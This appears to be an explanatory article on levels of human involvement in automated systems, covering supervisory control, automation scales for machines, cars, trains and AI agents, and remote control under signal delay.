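# Degrees of human involvement in automated systems, from remote control to starting and stopping

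## What a person does when a machine controls itself

Human involvement in an automated system is the share of the work that people still do, and it varies widely. The operator of a remotely controlled arm decides every movement. The supervisor of a chemical plant sets targets for the control computers and watches the results. A householder may set a heating dial in October and leave it until spring. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, ask which decisions the person makes in each arrangement, which the machine makes, and where the arrangement fails. They developed their concepts around aircraft, power stations and industrial robots, and some now apply them to software agents that write code.

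### The control loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing a state, comparing it with the desired state, and acting to reduce the difference. With a room thermostat, the occupant sets the dial to a target temperature, such as 20 degrees, which engineers call the setpoint. A sensor measures the air temperature. When the reading falls below the setpoint, a switch turns the heater on, and when the room has warmed enough, the switch turns it off. Engineers call the loop closed because each action changes the next measurement. The occupant chooses the target and can change it or cut the power, but otherwise does nothing to control the temperature.

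Without a sensor to measure the result, the control loop is open. A boiler on a timer burns for an hour every morning whether the house is cold or warm. It is automatic, but it cannot correct for an open window. Many household machines combine open and closed loops. A washing machine, for example, may heat its water to a measured temperature and then turn the drum for a fixed time.

The table shows who does each part of the loop in four kinds of machine.

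| | Sets the target | Senses the result | Chooses the next correction | Closes the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand saw | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Remotely controlled arm | Person | Person, through a window, camera or force feedback | Person | Person, through the link |
| Thermostat | Person | Machine | Machine, by one fixed rule | Machine |
| AI coding agent | Person | Machine | Machine, from many possible steps | Machine |

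In remote control, or teleoperation, a person still makes the moment-to-moment decisions, as the carpenter does, but from a distance and through a machine that carries them out. The thermostat is a self-controlling system, meaning a machine that closes its own control loop and needs no person for moment-to-moment decisions. The coding agent is also self-controlling, but it has far more latitude. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes a task, and the agent plans an approach, explores the existing code, runs commands and changes files. A thermostat can reach its target only by switching the heater, but a developer who delegates a task to an agent may not know beforehand how the agent will do it.

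### Distance and automation

"Remote" and "automatic" are separate properties, and there are real examples of every combination. They are easy to confuse because nobody has a hand on the machine in either case.

| | A person steers | The machine steers itself |
|---|---|---|
| Near | A driver at the wheel of an ordinary car | A thermostat; an elevator door that closes by itself |
| Far | Surgeons in New York operating on a patient in Strasbourg | A Mars rover driving between two points |

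In the transatlantic operation, the surgeons used a robot to remove a gallbladder and directed every cut, even though the signals made a round trip of more than 14,000 kilometres with a delay of 155 milliseconds. The elevator door closes without any decision by its passengers, who are only a step away. In undersea work, one operator works a mechanical arm from inside a submersible, while another works the same kind of arm from a ship on the surface. If the link is good enough, the two do the same job, and they differ in the cost and danger of putting a person under water.

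Distance is one reason to automate. *Autonomous Systems*, a NASA presentation by Terry Fong (2018), lists the conditions under which a spacecraft needs to make decisions on board, including when decisions must be made faster than the communication link allows. A long delay makes steering from afar slow or impossible, so engineers build the machine to control itself. The list also includes reasons unrelated to distance, such as lower cost and the uneven skill of human operators.

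### Supervisory control

Many automated systems require more of a person than a thermostat does but less than a steering wheel does. In supervisory control, a person gives a machine goals or plans, watches the results and intervenes at intervals, while the machine runs its own control loops. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, after Ferrell's experiments on operating remote arms through a delayed link. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes the definition that Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, gave in a 1992 book: one or more people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through its own actuators.

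The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, draws this analogy and adds that the intelligence of the staff determines how closely the manager has to be involved. It also separates a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer must close a loop through the outside world, acting on new information under a blanket authorisation. In the broad sense, the computer need only expand a command into detailed movements or condense data for display, even if it gets no feedback of its own. A supervisor who sees everything through the computer may be unable to tell the two apart, and so may not know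 whether the computer will correct for a disturbance.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five tasks, which an experiment with a mechanical arm illustrates on a small scale. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan connected the arm to a computer so that a person watching on television could either move it directly or hand parts of a job to the computer, such as taking a nut off a bolt.

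1. Planning is deciding what to do and how to do it, including the subgoals on the way and the point at which to stop.
2. Instructing, which Sheridan also calls teaching, is putting the plan into a form that the computer can execute. Here the person recorded positions of the hand and pressed buttons for commands such as grasping and opening.
3. Monitoring is watching the automatic work for failures and making small adjustments while it continues.
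4. Intervening is breaking into the loop to end a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand. The operator of this arm could pull on the control stick or press a stop button.
5. Learning is drawing on experience in order to plan better next time.

The tasks feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner cycle. Intervening leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning changes the planning more slowly still. Elsewhere, in *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he lists diagnosing a problem separately, between monitoring and intervening.

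In both the nut task and the digging task, the person handled whatever changed unpredictably from one run to the next. In the nut task, the person moved the hand to the nut, lined it up with the axis of rotation and gave the signal. The computer then turned the nut half a revolution, pulled back to test whether it had come free, and either repeated the turn or took the nut away. For digging, the person decided when and where to dig, and the computer did the scooping and dropping.

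Brooks and Sheridan compared this arrangement with four kinds of manual control on six jobs. It performed better than switches, a joystick, and a master arm whose movements the remote arm copied. A master arm that also let the operator feel the forces at the other end was slightly faster than the computer-aided method, but more prone to errors. The experiment was small. Most of the plotted averages come from two trained people, and the first author served as the experienced subject. The comparison does isolate the effect of who or what controls the loop, since the arm and the television view stayed the same. Brooks and Sheridan expected the computer-aided method to have a bigger advantage when the link was delayed or degraded, but had not yet tested that.

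Supervisory control usually takes one of two forms. A continuing process, such as power generation, keeps running as set until someone adjusts it. A machine that works by orders, such as the arm with its nut, receives an instruction, carries it out, reports back and waits for the next. If the supervisor looks away, a continuing process keeps running with any fault uncorrected, while the arm finishes its order and stops.

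A supervisor does not have to perform all five tasks. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic systems make the most urgent interventions, inserting boron rods and injecting coolant in response to extreme abnormalities. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures themselves. In a simpler case, the same report counts an elevator operator as a supervisor, even though all the operator does is press the "door open" button for a late passenger, overriding the automatic closing.

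Coding agents have changed the balance among the tasks. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers, each supervising agents on a piece of their own work for about 40 minutes, and asked them to draw how they did it. Planning now included the first round of instructing, because a plan in plain language already serves as the agent's instruction; "the planning itself was the teaching", one developer said. Monitoring had split into watching the agent work, waiting while it ran, and reviewing what it had finished. While waiting, some developers instructed other agents, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Developers kept some of what they learned in files that guide the agent next time, instead of in their heads. The researchers had shown the participants Sheridan's five stages before they drew anything, so the differences from his scheme are stronger evidence than the similarities.

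The same team then collected 102 Reddit threads about supervising agents, drew 30 at random and marked 1,114 relevant passages in them. Of these, 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. The counts reflect what developers choose to write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. Still, they fit *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper that argues that close monitoring defeats the purpose of automating and that human attention drifts anyway. Effective supervision, it concludes, therefore moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

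### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe the human role in such work as being in, on or out of the loop. An early use of "out of the loop" is in a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace for automated aircraft control, in which a computer directs the planes instead of the human controller. The patent doesn't define the phrase, and later writers defined it in several ways. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) report in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* that their own working group of human factors specialists began with fundamentally different ideas of what "the loop" was.

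Merat and colleagues classify drivers by whether they physically control the vehicle and whether they monitor the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who only monitors, while automation steers and brakes, is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring requires understanding what is happening and how it will develop, as well as looking at the road. Merat and colleagues treat the three conditions as parts of a continuum. For instance, a system that steers by itself but lets the driver feel the forces through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

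Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which loop is meant. Driving has three nested loops: steering and braking, which run on a scale of milliseconds to seconds; manoeuvres such as lane changes, on seconds to minutes; and navigation, on minutes to hours. A passenger who types an address into a driverless taxi takes part only in the outermost loop, navigation.

Outside driving research, the terms are used more loosely. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to. A person asleep beside a stop button would arguably be on the loop in this sense, but is out of the loop by the definition of Merat and colleagues.

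Wilson and colleagues object to using the metaphor of a human "in the loop" for AI decision systems. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. In a control loop, commands go out to the thing being measured, and new measurements come back. Many decision systems lack that return path. Software that scores job applications issues a verdict, but the consequences do not come back as its next measurement, so there is no loop for the human reviewer to be in. The phrase then reassures the public without describing what the reviewer sees or can change, a practice they call humanwashing. The objection is a good one for scoring software, but it is weaker for a coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and edits the code again, because the result of each edit comes back to the agent.

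### Automation and autonomy

Engineers often use "automation" for a machine that follows a procedure and "autonomy" for one that works out what to do. In Fong's account, automation replaces human labour with mechanical or electronic devices but still needs command and control, such as a planned set of instructions. Autonomy is the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, which requires a system to be self-directed and self-sufficient. Fong's example of automation is the A-Train, a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track. The example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover, which can drive from point to point on Mars using stereo cameras and onboard path planning.

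Much of the difference between automation and autonomy comes from the machine's surroundings. *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019) associates automation with a closed world, which designers control so thoroughly that the machine needs little or no sensing. It associates autonomy with an open world, where any model is partly wrong in unpredictable ways, so the machine has to sense what is relevant and adapt.

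There is little agreement, however, on exactly what "autonomous" means, as the thermostat shows. The engineering chapter *Automated control and autonomy* defines an autonomous system as one that can perform its intended tasks from its current state, knowledge and sensing, without human intervention. A thermostat seems to meet this definition. It does not seem to meet that of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, under which an automated system executes a fixed procedure on defined inputs, while an autonomous one infers suitable actions from its goals. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis measures autonomy by how much uncertainty a system can cope with while still reaching its goals, whatever means it uses. On that measure a thermostat has a small amount of autonomy, since it handles changes in the weather and little else. Under all three definitions,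 the occupant still decides to set the dial to 20 degrees.

The word "autonomous" is therefore a poor guide to what people still do. Fong points out that humans can be an integral part of an autonomous system. *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for an aviation panel on remotely piloted aircraft, recommends that the panel leave autonomy out of its scope. It proposes describing automation by naming the automated system and task, and the context in which they run automatically.

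## Scales that rank human involvement

Many engineers describe automation with a number instead of the word "autonomous". A level of automation is a step on a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much a person does. Most of these scales start with manual work and end with a machine that works alone, but the steps in between are based on different things. One scale is based on who makes a single decision, another on who drives a car, and a recent one on what the user of an AI agent can still do.

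### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The report reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. Divers were then close to the greatest depths at which they could safely work, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied undersea jobs alone. The scale covers the options in between, where a computer takes over part of the work.

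The table lists the levels in the short form that later writers usually quote, and its last column adds what happens if the operator does not respond.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
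| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator | The computer acts |

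Suppose an undersea vehicle is inspecting a pipeline and a fallen cable blocks its path. It can go over the cable, or around it to the left or right.

- **Level 1:** The operator studies the video and sonar, works out the three routes, picks one and steers the vehicle along it.
- **Level 4:** The computer works out the routes and recommends the left one. The operator can take that advice or ignore it, and still has to carry out the manoeuvre.
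- **Level 5:** The computer recommends the left route and waits. If the operator says yes, the vehicle drives itself around the cable.
- **Level 6:** The computer announces that it will go left in 20 seconds, and the operator has that long to stop it.
- **Level 10:** The computer picks a route and takes it, whatever the operator thinks.

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator's role changes from approving an action to vetoing it. If the operator is on the telephone, the vehicle at level 5 stays where it is, while the vehicle at level 6 goes left. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns after the vehicle moves. The ten levels are therefore at best in order, but not evenly spaced. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships, groups them into four categories, with one boundary between levels 5 and 6. Its scale is one of several in the National Academies'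 *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, with arrows showing which led to which. Each level combined a few elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human what happened. A footnote allowed for other variations. The ten-line version, from a 2000 paper, makes the computer the subject of nearly every line and leaves out most of what the human does.

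The short version of level 6 mentions only the veto. Johnson and colleagues redrew the level to show what this omits, and added the reporting step from level 8. In their diagram, the human can request options, request a selection, approve the action and ask for a report. The computer gets the options, selects one, starts the action and reports.

The original title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Getting past the cable is roughly such a step. Inspecting the whole pipeline takes hundreds of them, and the operator might leave the steering to the computer while personally judging every suspected crack.

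### Four functions with separate ratings

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem in their 2000 paper. They observed that the ten levels mainly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. Before anyone can choose a route around the cable, a person or machine has to detect the cable and work out where it lies. They therefore divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, from low to high, so a system gets four ratings instead of one.

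The collision avoidance system on an airliner, called TCAS, shows why the separate ratings are useful.

| Function | What TCAS does | What the pilots do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Queries the transponders of nearby aircraft | Look outside and listen to the radio | High |
| Analysing it | Calculates how soon another aircraft could come dangerously close | Check the traffic display | High |
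| Deciding | Selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it | Follow it unless that would be unsafe | Moderate; about level 4 of the ten |
| Acting | Nothing, on most aircraft | Fly the manoeuvre | Low |

On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre. This raises the fourth rating but not the other three, a difference that an overall score of "medium" would hide. The rating for deciding is still rather crude. Level 4 means that the computer suggests one option, but aviation rules require pilots to follow the instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

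Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, built the four functions into its own scale, which the National Academies reproduce. At the middle degree, A2, the ship's system gathers and analyses the information and initiates the action, but a human has to confirm the decision. At the top two degrees, A3 and A4, the system performs all four functions. It always informs a human of its decisions at A3, but only in an emergency at A4. Informing people is not one of the four functions, although three of the ten levels in the older scale deal with it.

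### Cars, trains and AI agents

SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, publishes the standard scale for road vehicles, J3016. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches for hazards and responds to them, who takes over when the automation cannot continue, and whether the automation works only in certain places and conditions. At level 1 the car continuously controls either steering or speed. At level 2 it controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road. The large change comes at level 3, where the car also watches the road and the driver only has to take over on request. At level 4 the car can also bring itself to a safe state without a driver's help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

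Levels in J3016 apply to a feature while it is running, not to the whole car. A car with a level 2 motorway feature is at level 0 when the driver has switched off all assistance.

The International Electrotechnical Commission grades the automation of urban railways by which jobs remain for staff, such as driving, watching the track, operating the doors and handling emergencies. On London's Victoria line, at grade 2, drivers close the doors and start the train, which then runs to the next station and stops by itself. The Docklands Light Railway, at grade 3, has no driver, but an attendant on board operates the doors. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, at grade 4, has no staff on the train, but people in a control room supervise the line.

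Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To separate autonomy from ability, they imagine an agent with the same model and tools at every level, and ask it each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

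As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked, and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and divides up the work, perhaps delegating the reading and keeping the data analysis. If the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can take over any part of the agent's work.

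A consultant has less direct control. The user can comment on the plan, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to edit its output or take over. The agent asks the consultant which areas of the literature to explore further. An approver can see the plan but not comment on it, and the agent contacts the approver only when it needs something like a password or permission for a consequential action. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent with a consultant may ask what the user wants from the final report, while an agent with an approver picks the report's format and asks for confirmation. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

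The table puts the three scales side by side and shows what the person still does at each step.

| Step | Road vehicles: SAE level | Trains: grade of automation | AI agents: user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the driving, perhaps with warnings | Drives by sight, without automatic protection | No such level |
| 1 | Drives, with continuous help on steering or speed | Drives, while a safety system guards against excess speed and passing stop signals | Operator: plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help |
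| 2 | Watches the road constantly and corrects the car | Closes the doors, starts the train, watches the track | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Takes over when the car requests it | Travels as an attendant; may operate the doors, and helps in emergencies | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback, and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Nothing while driving, within the car's set conditions | Nothing on board; supervises from a control room | Approver: clears obstacles and approves consequential actions |
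| 5 | Nothing while driving, anywhere | No such grade | Observer: reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The same level number means different degrees of human involvement in different columns. A passenger in a level 4 car can sleep, while the user of a level 4 agent may have to answer a question before the work can continue. The SAE column describes the driver's role, the railway column describes the staff's, and the last column describes the role of whoever made the request. Feng and colleagues allow that requester to be another AI agent, so in a chain of agents the "operator" at level 1 may be software, with no person involved at that point.

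Role names can mislead because different scales may give the same name to different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify agents, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the consultant is an AI that takes a substantial part in the work, but only when a human calls on it. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant and the AI leads.

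### Objections to a single ladder

A single scale can mix up how far people are from the machine with how much the machine does for itself. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy for ships. Degree 1 is a crewed ship with some automated processes. Degree 2 is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, degree 3 is a remotely controlled ship without them, and degree 4 is a ship whose operating system makes its own decisions. Between degrees 1 and 3 the people move ashore, but the ship need not make any more decisions itself. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships separates the two measures in a grid. One axis shows how much the ship does for itself, and the other shows whether people are on the bridge, elsewhere on board, or not on board.

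Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the steps are always in the right order. The ten-level scale ranks a computer that narrows down the options below one that selects an action. But if the human has no other way of knowing what the options were, the computer that filters them may hold most of the power. In the case of the fallen cable, an operator who sees only "left" and "right" cannot choose to go over it. An operator at level 6 who saw all three routes and had enough time to object could have more influence, even though level 6 is three levels higher on the scale.

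The rating also depends on how much of the work counts as the task, so a level means little without a statement of the task and conditions. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's race for driverless cars. The cars were fully autonomous at navigating the course but far from autonomous at going out for groceries. Some of the unsuccessful cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They too would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road.

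The Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, gave the US military similar advice in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" and recommended that the department abandon the concept. One reason was that a mission requires several functions at once, and a person may need to control some of them while the computer handles others. A drone could fly its route by itself while a person decides where to point the camera, so it would be at two levels at once. The division of work may also change between take-off, search and landing. The board instead proposed examining each design in three ways: how cognitive work is divided at each rank of the command structure, how that division changes over the mission, and what the design gives up for its gains.

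The panel thought the military made too little use of proven automated functions such as automatic landing and waypoint navigation, in which a vehicle follows a series of set positions. It described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to extensive delegation, but objected to assigning a whole vehicle to one point on that continuum.

The deepest objection is that the levels leave out interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other. To judge whether to approve "left" at level 5, the operator of the undersea vehicle needs to know why the computer chose it and how confident it is. The computer may need to be told that the operator wants to keep clear of a fragile instrument nearby. Johnson and colleagues drew up a table of such needs for level 6, including preferences, constraints, reasons and progress reports, none of which appear in the level itself.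 Two systems at the same level can therefore be very different to work with.

The effect of a change in level is just as hard to see. If the computer starts selecting actions without being asked, it moves up the scale, but according to Johnson and colleagues, the human also loses a chance to direct it and may lose sight of the alternatives. They make the same criticism of the 2000 model, which rates four functions separately and so shows how they differ but not how the work on one depends on the work on another. A sequence of steps also doesn't suit people and machines that work simultaneously. Sheridan's laboratory had distinguished sharing control, in which both work on a task at once, from trading control, in which one hands the task to the other, and the scale mostly describes trading.

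Finally, moving up a scale can increase the work people have to do, though the scales can suggest the opposite. The Defense Science Board found that the military had rushed unmanned systems into combat and then needed additional staff to work around their limitations. It also found that some new capabilities required so many more people and so much training that the operating costs were unsustainable. These cases are evidence about poor design and hurried deployment as much as about automation in general, but they show that an organisation can grow even as a machine takes over one of its functions. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank wrote that computers might replace some human functions in remote control but would increase the demands on others.

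After 2012, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues responded to the panel's report with *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which described what they considered widespread misconceptions about such systems. Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2011 critique, so the two articles are not independent.

Defenders of the scales reply that a list of levels describes design options and does not prescribe any of them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this was the original purpose, and in 2000 Sheridan expressed surprise that people had taken the published levels so seriously. Feng and colleagues take the same position on AI agents. They say that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that more autonomy does not simply make an agent better. They present their worked examples as descriptions, not as the best way to build each level.

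Engineers can use a level as a starting point for analysis and analyze the interaction with the human separately. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) do this in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, which covers systems that people and automation control together. They treat each level as a design variant with its own set of permitted actions. They then build a simplified model of human behavior and calculate whether the automation could keep the system safe using only those actions. If it could not, designers can give the automation different actions or refine the model of the human. They have so far tried the method only on a simplified driving scenario.

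The reply is convincing against the charge that the scales tell designers to automate as much as possible. It is weaker against the charge that they leave out interdependence, because a description can be incomplete without prescribing anything. It is also harder to defend once an organisation attaches rules to the levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to assess the agents they build, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues themselves propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

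Such rules can miss much of the risk. An agent that can use only a calculator may do little harm even when it runs unattended at a high level, while an agent with access to a company's files could do a great deal of harm at a lower one. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that first needs a simple yes from a user carry similar risks, although they are at different levels.

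Assigning the level is a problem too. In the test that Feng and colleagues sketch, an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it gets level 5. If not, the user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent built to wait for permission and an agent not good enough to finish the work alone would both stall in the first round, and they could get the same level.

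## Remote control and the limit set by signal delay

At the lowest level of most scales of automation, a person makes every decision as the work goes along. When that person is far from the machine, the communication link adds a delay between sending a command and seeing its effect. Remote control with a short delay is much like working on site, but a long delay makes continuous steering unworkable, and the operator has to control the machine in some other way.

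### The round trip

Direct remote control repeats the same four steps.

1. A camera on the machine records the scene, and the link carries the picture to the operator.
2. The operator compares the picture with the intended result and decides on a correction.
3. The link carries the command to the machine.
4. The machine moves, and the camera records the result.

Signal delay is the time between an operator giving a command and seeing its effect, so it includes both trips over the link. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds each way between the Earth and the Moon. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) therefore used a delay of 2.6 seconds to study the steering of a lunar vehicle. A relay satellite and processing can lengthen the delay to five or six seconds.

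On Earth, distance matters much less. A thousand miles adds about 5 milliseconds, while a person needs a few hundred milliseconds to react. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) list other sources of delay in remote driving, including sensor data processing, the network and the vehicle's actuators. The network delay varies with location, congestion and weather. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres, about its own length, before the delay has passed. In an emergency, this adds to the distance the car covers while the operator reacts and the brakes work.

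### Why delay makes steering unstable

Suppose a vehicle is *x* metres to one side of a line, and the operator moves it back at a speed equal to *K* times the error on the screen. *K* measures how strongly the operator corrects. At *K* = 1 per second, an error of 1 metre leads to a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. With a delay of *T*, each correction depends on where the vehicle was *T* seconds earlier:

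dx/dt = −K · x(t − T)

Without delay, the error shrinks for any positive *K*, and a larger *K* makes it shrink faster. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds and *K* = 1, the error grows. A vehicle that starts 1 metre to the right of its line crosses it after 1 second, but the commands still arriving are based on pictures taken before it moved, so they keep it moving left at full speed. After 2.6 seconds it is 1.6 metres to the left. Commands based on the crossing arrive only after 3.6 seconds, when the vehicle is 2.1 metres to the left. The next swing is larger. With *K* = 0.3, the vehicle overshoots by only about 28 centimetres and then settles.

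At the boundary between these two cases, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so the position follows a steady wave, x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives

ω sin(ωt) = K cos(ωt − ωT).

A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides of the equation match when ωT = π/2 and K = ω. The limit is therefore KT = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away when KT is below this limit and grow when it is above. At the limit, a full swing takes four times the delay.

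An operator who wants no overshoot has to correct more gently, keeping *KT* below 1/e, or about 0.37. The table applies both limits to three delays, including 25 minutes, a typical round-trip signal time to Mars.

| Delay | Highest stable *K* | Highest *K* without overshoot | One full swing at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 5.2 per second | 1.2 per second | 1.2 seconds |
| 2.6 seconds (Moon) | 0.60 per second | 0.14 per second | 10.4 seconds |
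| 25 minutes (Mars) | 0.063 per minute | 0.015 per minute | 100 minutes |

On Mars, an operator who wanted no overshoot could correct an error of 1 metre at only 1.5 centimetres per minute.

A real car is harder to steer than this model, because the wheel changes the car's heading and the heading then changes its position, so a mistake builds up twice. But people can remember their recent commands and look ahead along the road, which makes steering easier. In an earlier test by Leslie, 31 people tried to match a moving pattern of lights through delays of up to 10 seconds. Without delay, they could follow changes of up to about 0.8 cycles per second. For delays longer than 1 second, the limit was roughly 0.14/T^0.7 cycles per second. At the Moon's delay, that is one cycle every 14 seconds, fairly close to the 10.4 seconds in the table.

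### Ferrell's experiments and move-and-wait

An operator can avoid the instability by using a move-and-wait strategy instead of steering continuously. William Ferrell, who began testing people on remote arms with a signal delay at MIT in 1962, found that they came up with this strategy on their own. They made a movement without feedback, waited to see where it had taken the arm, and then made a correction.

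Ferrell's "minimal manipulator" could move in two directions and close its grip. In one experiment with Sheridan, people used such a device to grasp a small block through delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the remote hand clearly, but not the controls in their own hand. They moved and waited so consistently that a short formula predicted their times:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (reaction time + delay)

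Ferrell and Sheridan set the reaction time at 0.2 seconds. If a task takes 5 seconds without delay and needs four waits, the formula gives 9.8 seconds at a delay of 1 second and 18.6 seconds at 3.2 seconds. The delay slows the work, but the operator can still do it accurately. The number of waits depends on the task's difficulty, which Ferrell measured by comparing the distance to be moved with the margin for error at the end.

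Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test on a more realistic arm, with six joints that followed the operator's arm and hand. Black produced a 3.5-second delay by running one videotape through two recorders, with the recording head of the first 26 inches from the playback head of the second. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials with and without the delay.

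All the students adopted move-and-wait, although nobody had told them about it. Their first movements were too large, but the overshoot shrank with practice. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay hampered the final positioning of an object most, because this took many small moves with a wait after each. Black repeated any trial in which the student disturbed the objects so much that the task changed, so the times exclude the worst mistakes.

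While waiting, the students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil a precise alignment. They also sometimes pressed the jaws against the table without realising it, because Black had switched off the arm's force feedback.

Force feedback sped up the work in Brooks and Sheridan's tests when there was no signal delay. Over a delayed link, the force reaches the operator's hand late. If it pushes the hand aside, that movement becomes a new command, which can produce another late force. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) covers "wave variables", a way of encoding motion and force so that the link cannot add energy to this cycle.

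### Driving on the Moon

Move-and-wait suits a stationary block, but a moving vehicle keeps going while its driver waits, so the driver must either stop repeatedly or accept a larger error. In experiments that Leslie and colleagues summarise, Adams had people steer a robot vehicle along a course at about 3 km/h. They kept it on target 98% of the time without delay, 85% with a delay of 0.5 seconds, 55% with 1 second and 25% with 2 seconds.

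The Soviet Union drove two rovers on the Moon despite the signal delay. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and travelled more than 10 kilometres, and Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometres in 1973. A crew of five on Earth controlled each rover: a commander, a driver, a navigator, an engineer and an operator who kept the antenna pointed at Earth. The driver sent commands to go forwards or backwards, turn or stop.

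The driver worked from a series of still pictures. Lunokhod 2's navigation camera sent one every 3 to 21 seconds, depending on the setting, so the wait for the next picture could be longer than the radio delay. At 1 km/h, with a picture every 11 seconds, the rover could travel almost 4 metres before the driver saw the effect of a command. The rovers had only two speeds, about 1 and 2 km/h. People controlled all the driving, except that a rover stopped automatically if it tilted too far, without waiting for a signal from Earth.

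### Predictive displays

A predictive display changes only what the operator sees, and the operator still makes every decision. A computer at the operator's end stores the commands of the last few seconds, calculates where they will take the vehicle, and draws a marker there. The operator then steers the marker, which responds at once. If the calculation were perfect, the delay would no longer be part of the operator's control loop and would no longer limit *K*. In practice, the computer cannot predict a slipping wheel or an unmapped bump.

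Leslie and colleagues tested such a display on 30 Stanford students in a driving simulator. The students saw a road printed on a moving roll of paper, through a television camera and a mirror that turned with the steering. Each student did 48 runs, covering every combination of four speeds from 2 to 5 miles per hour, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of control (no delay, a 2.6-second delay, and the same delay with the predictive marker).

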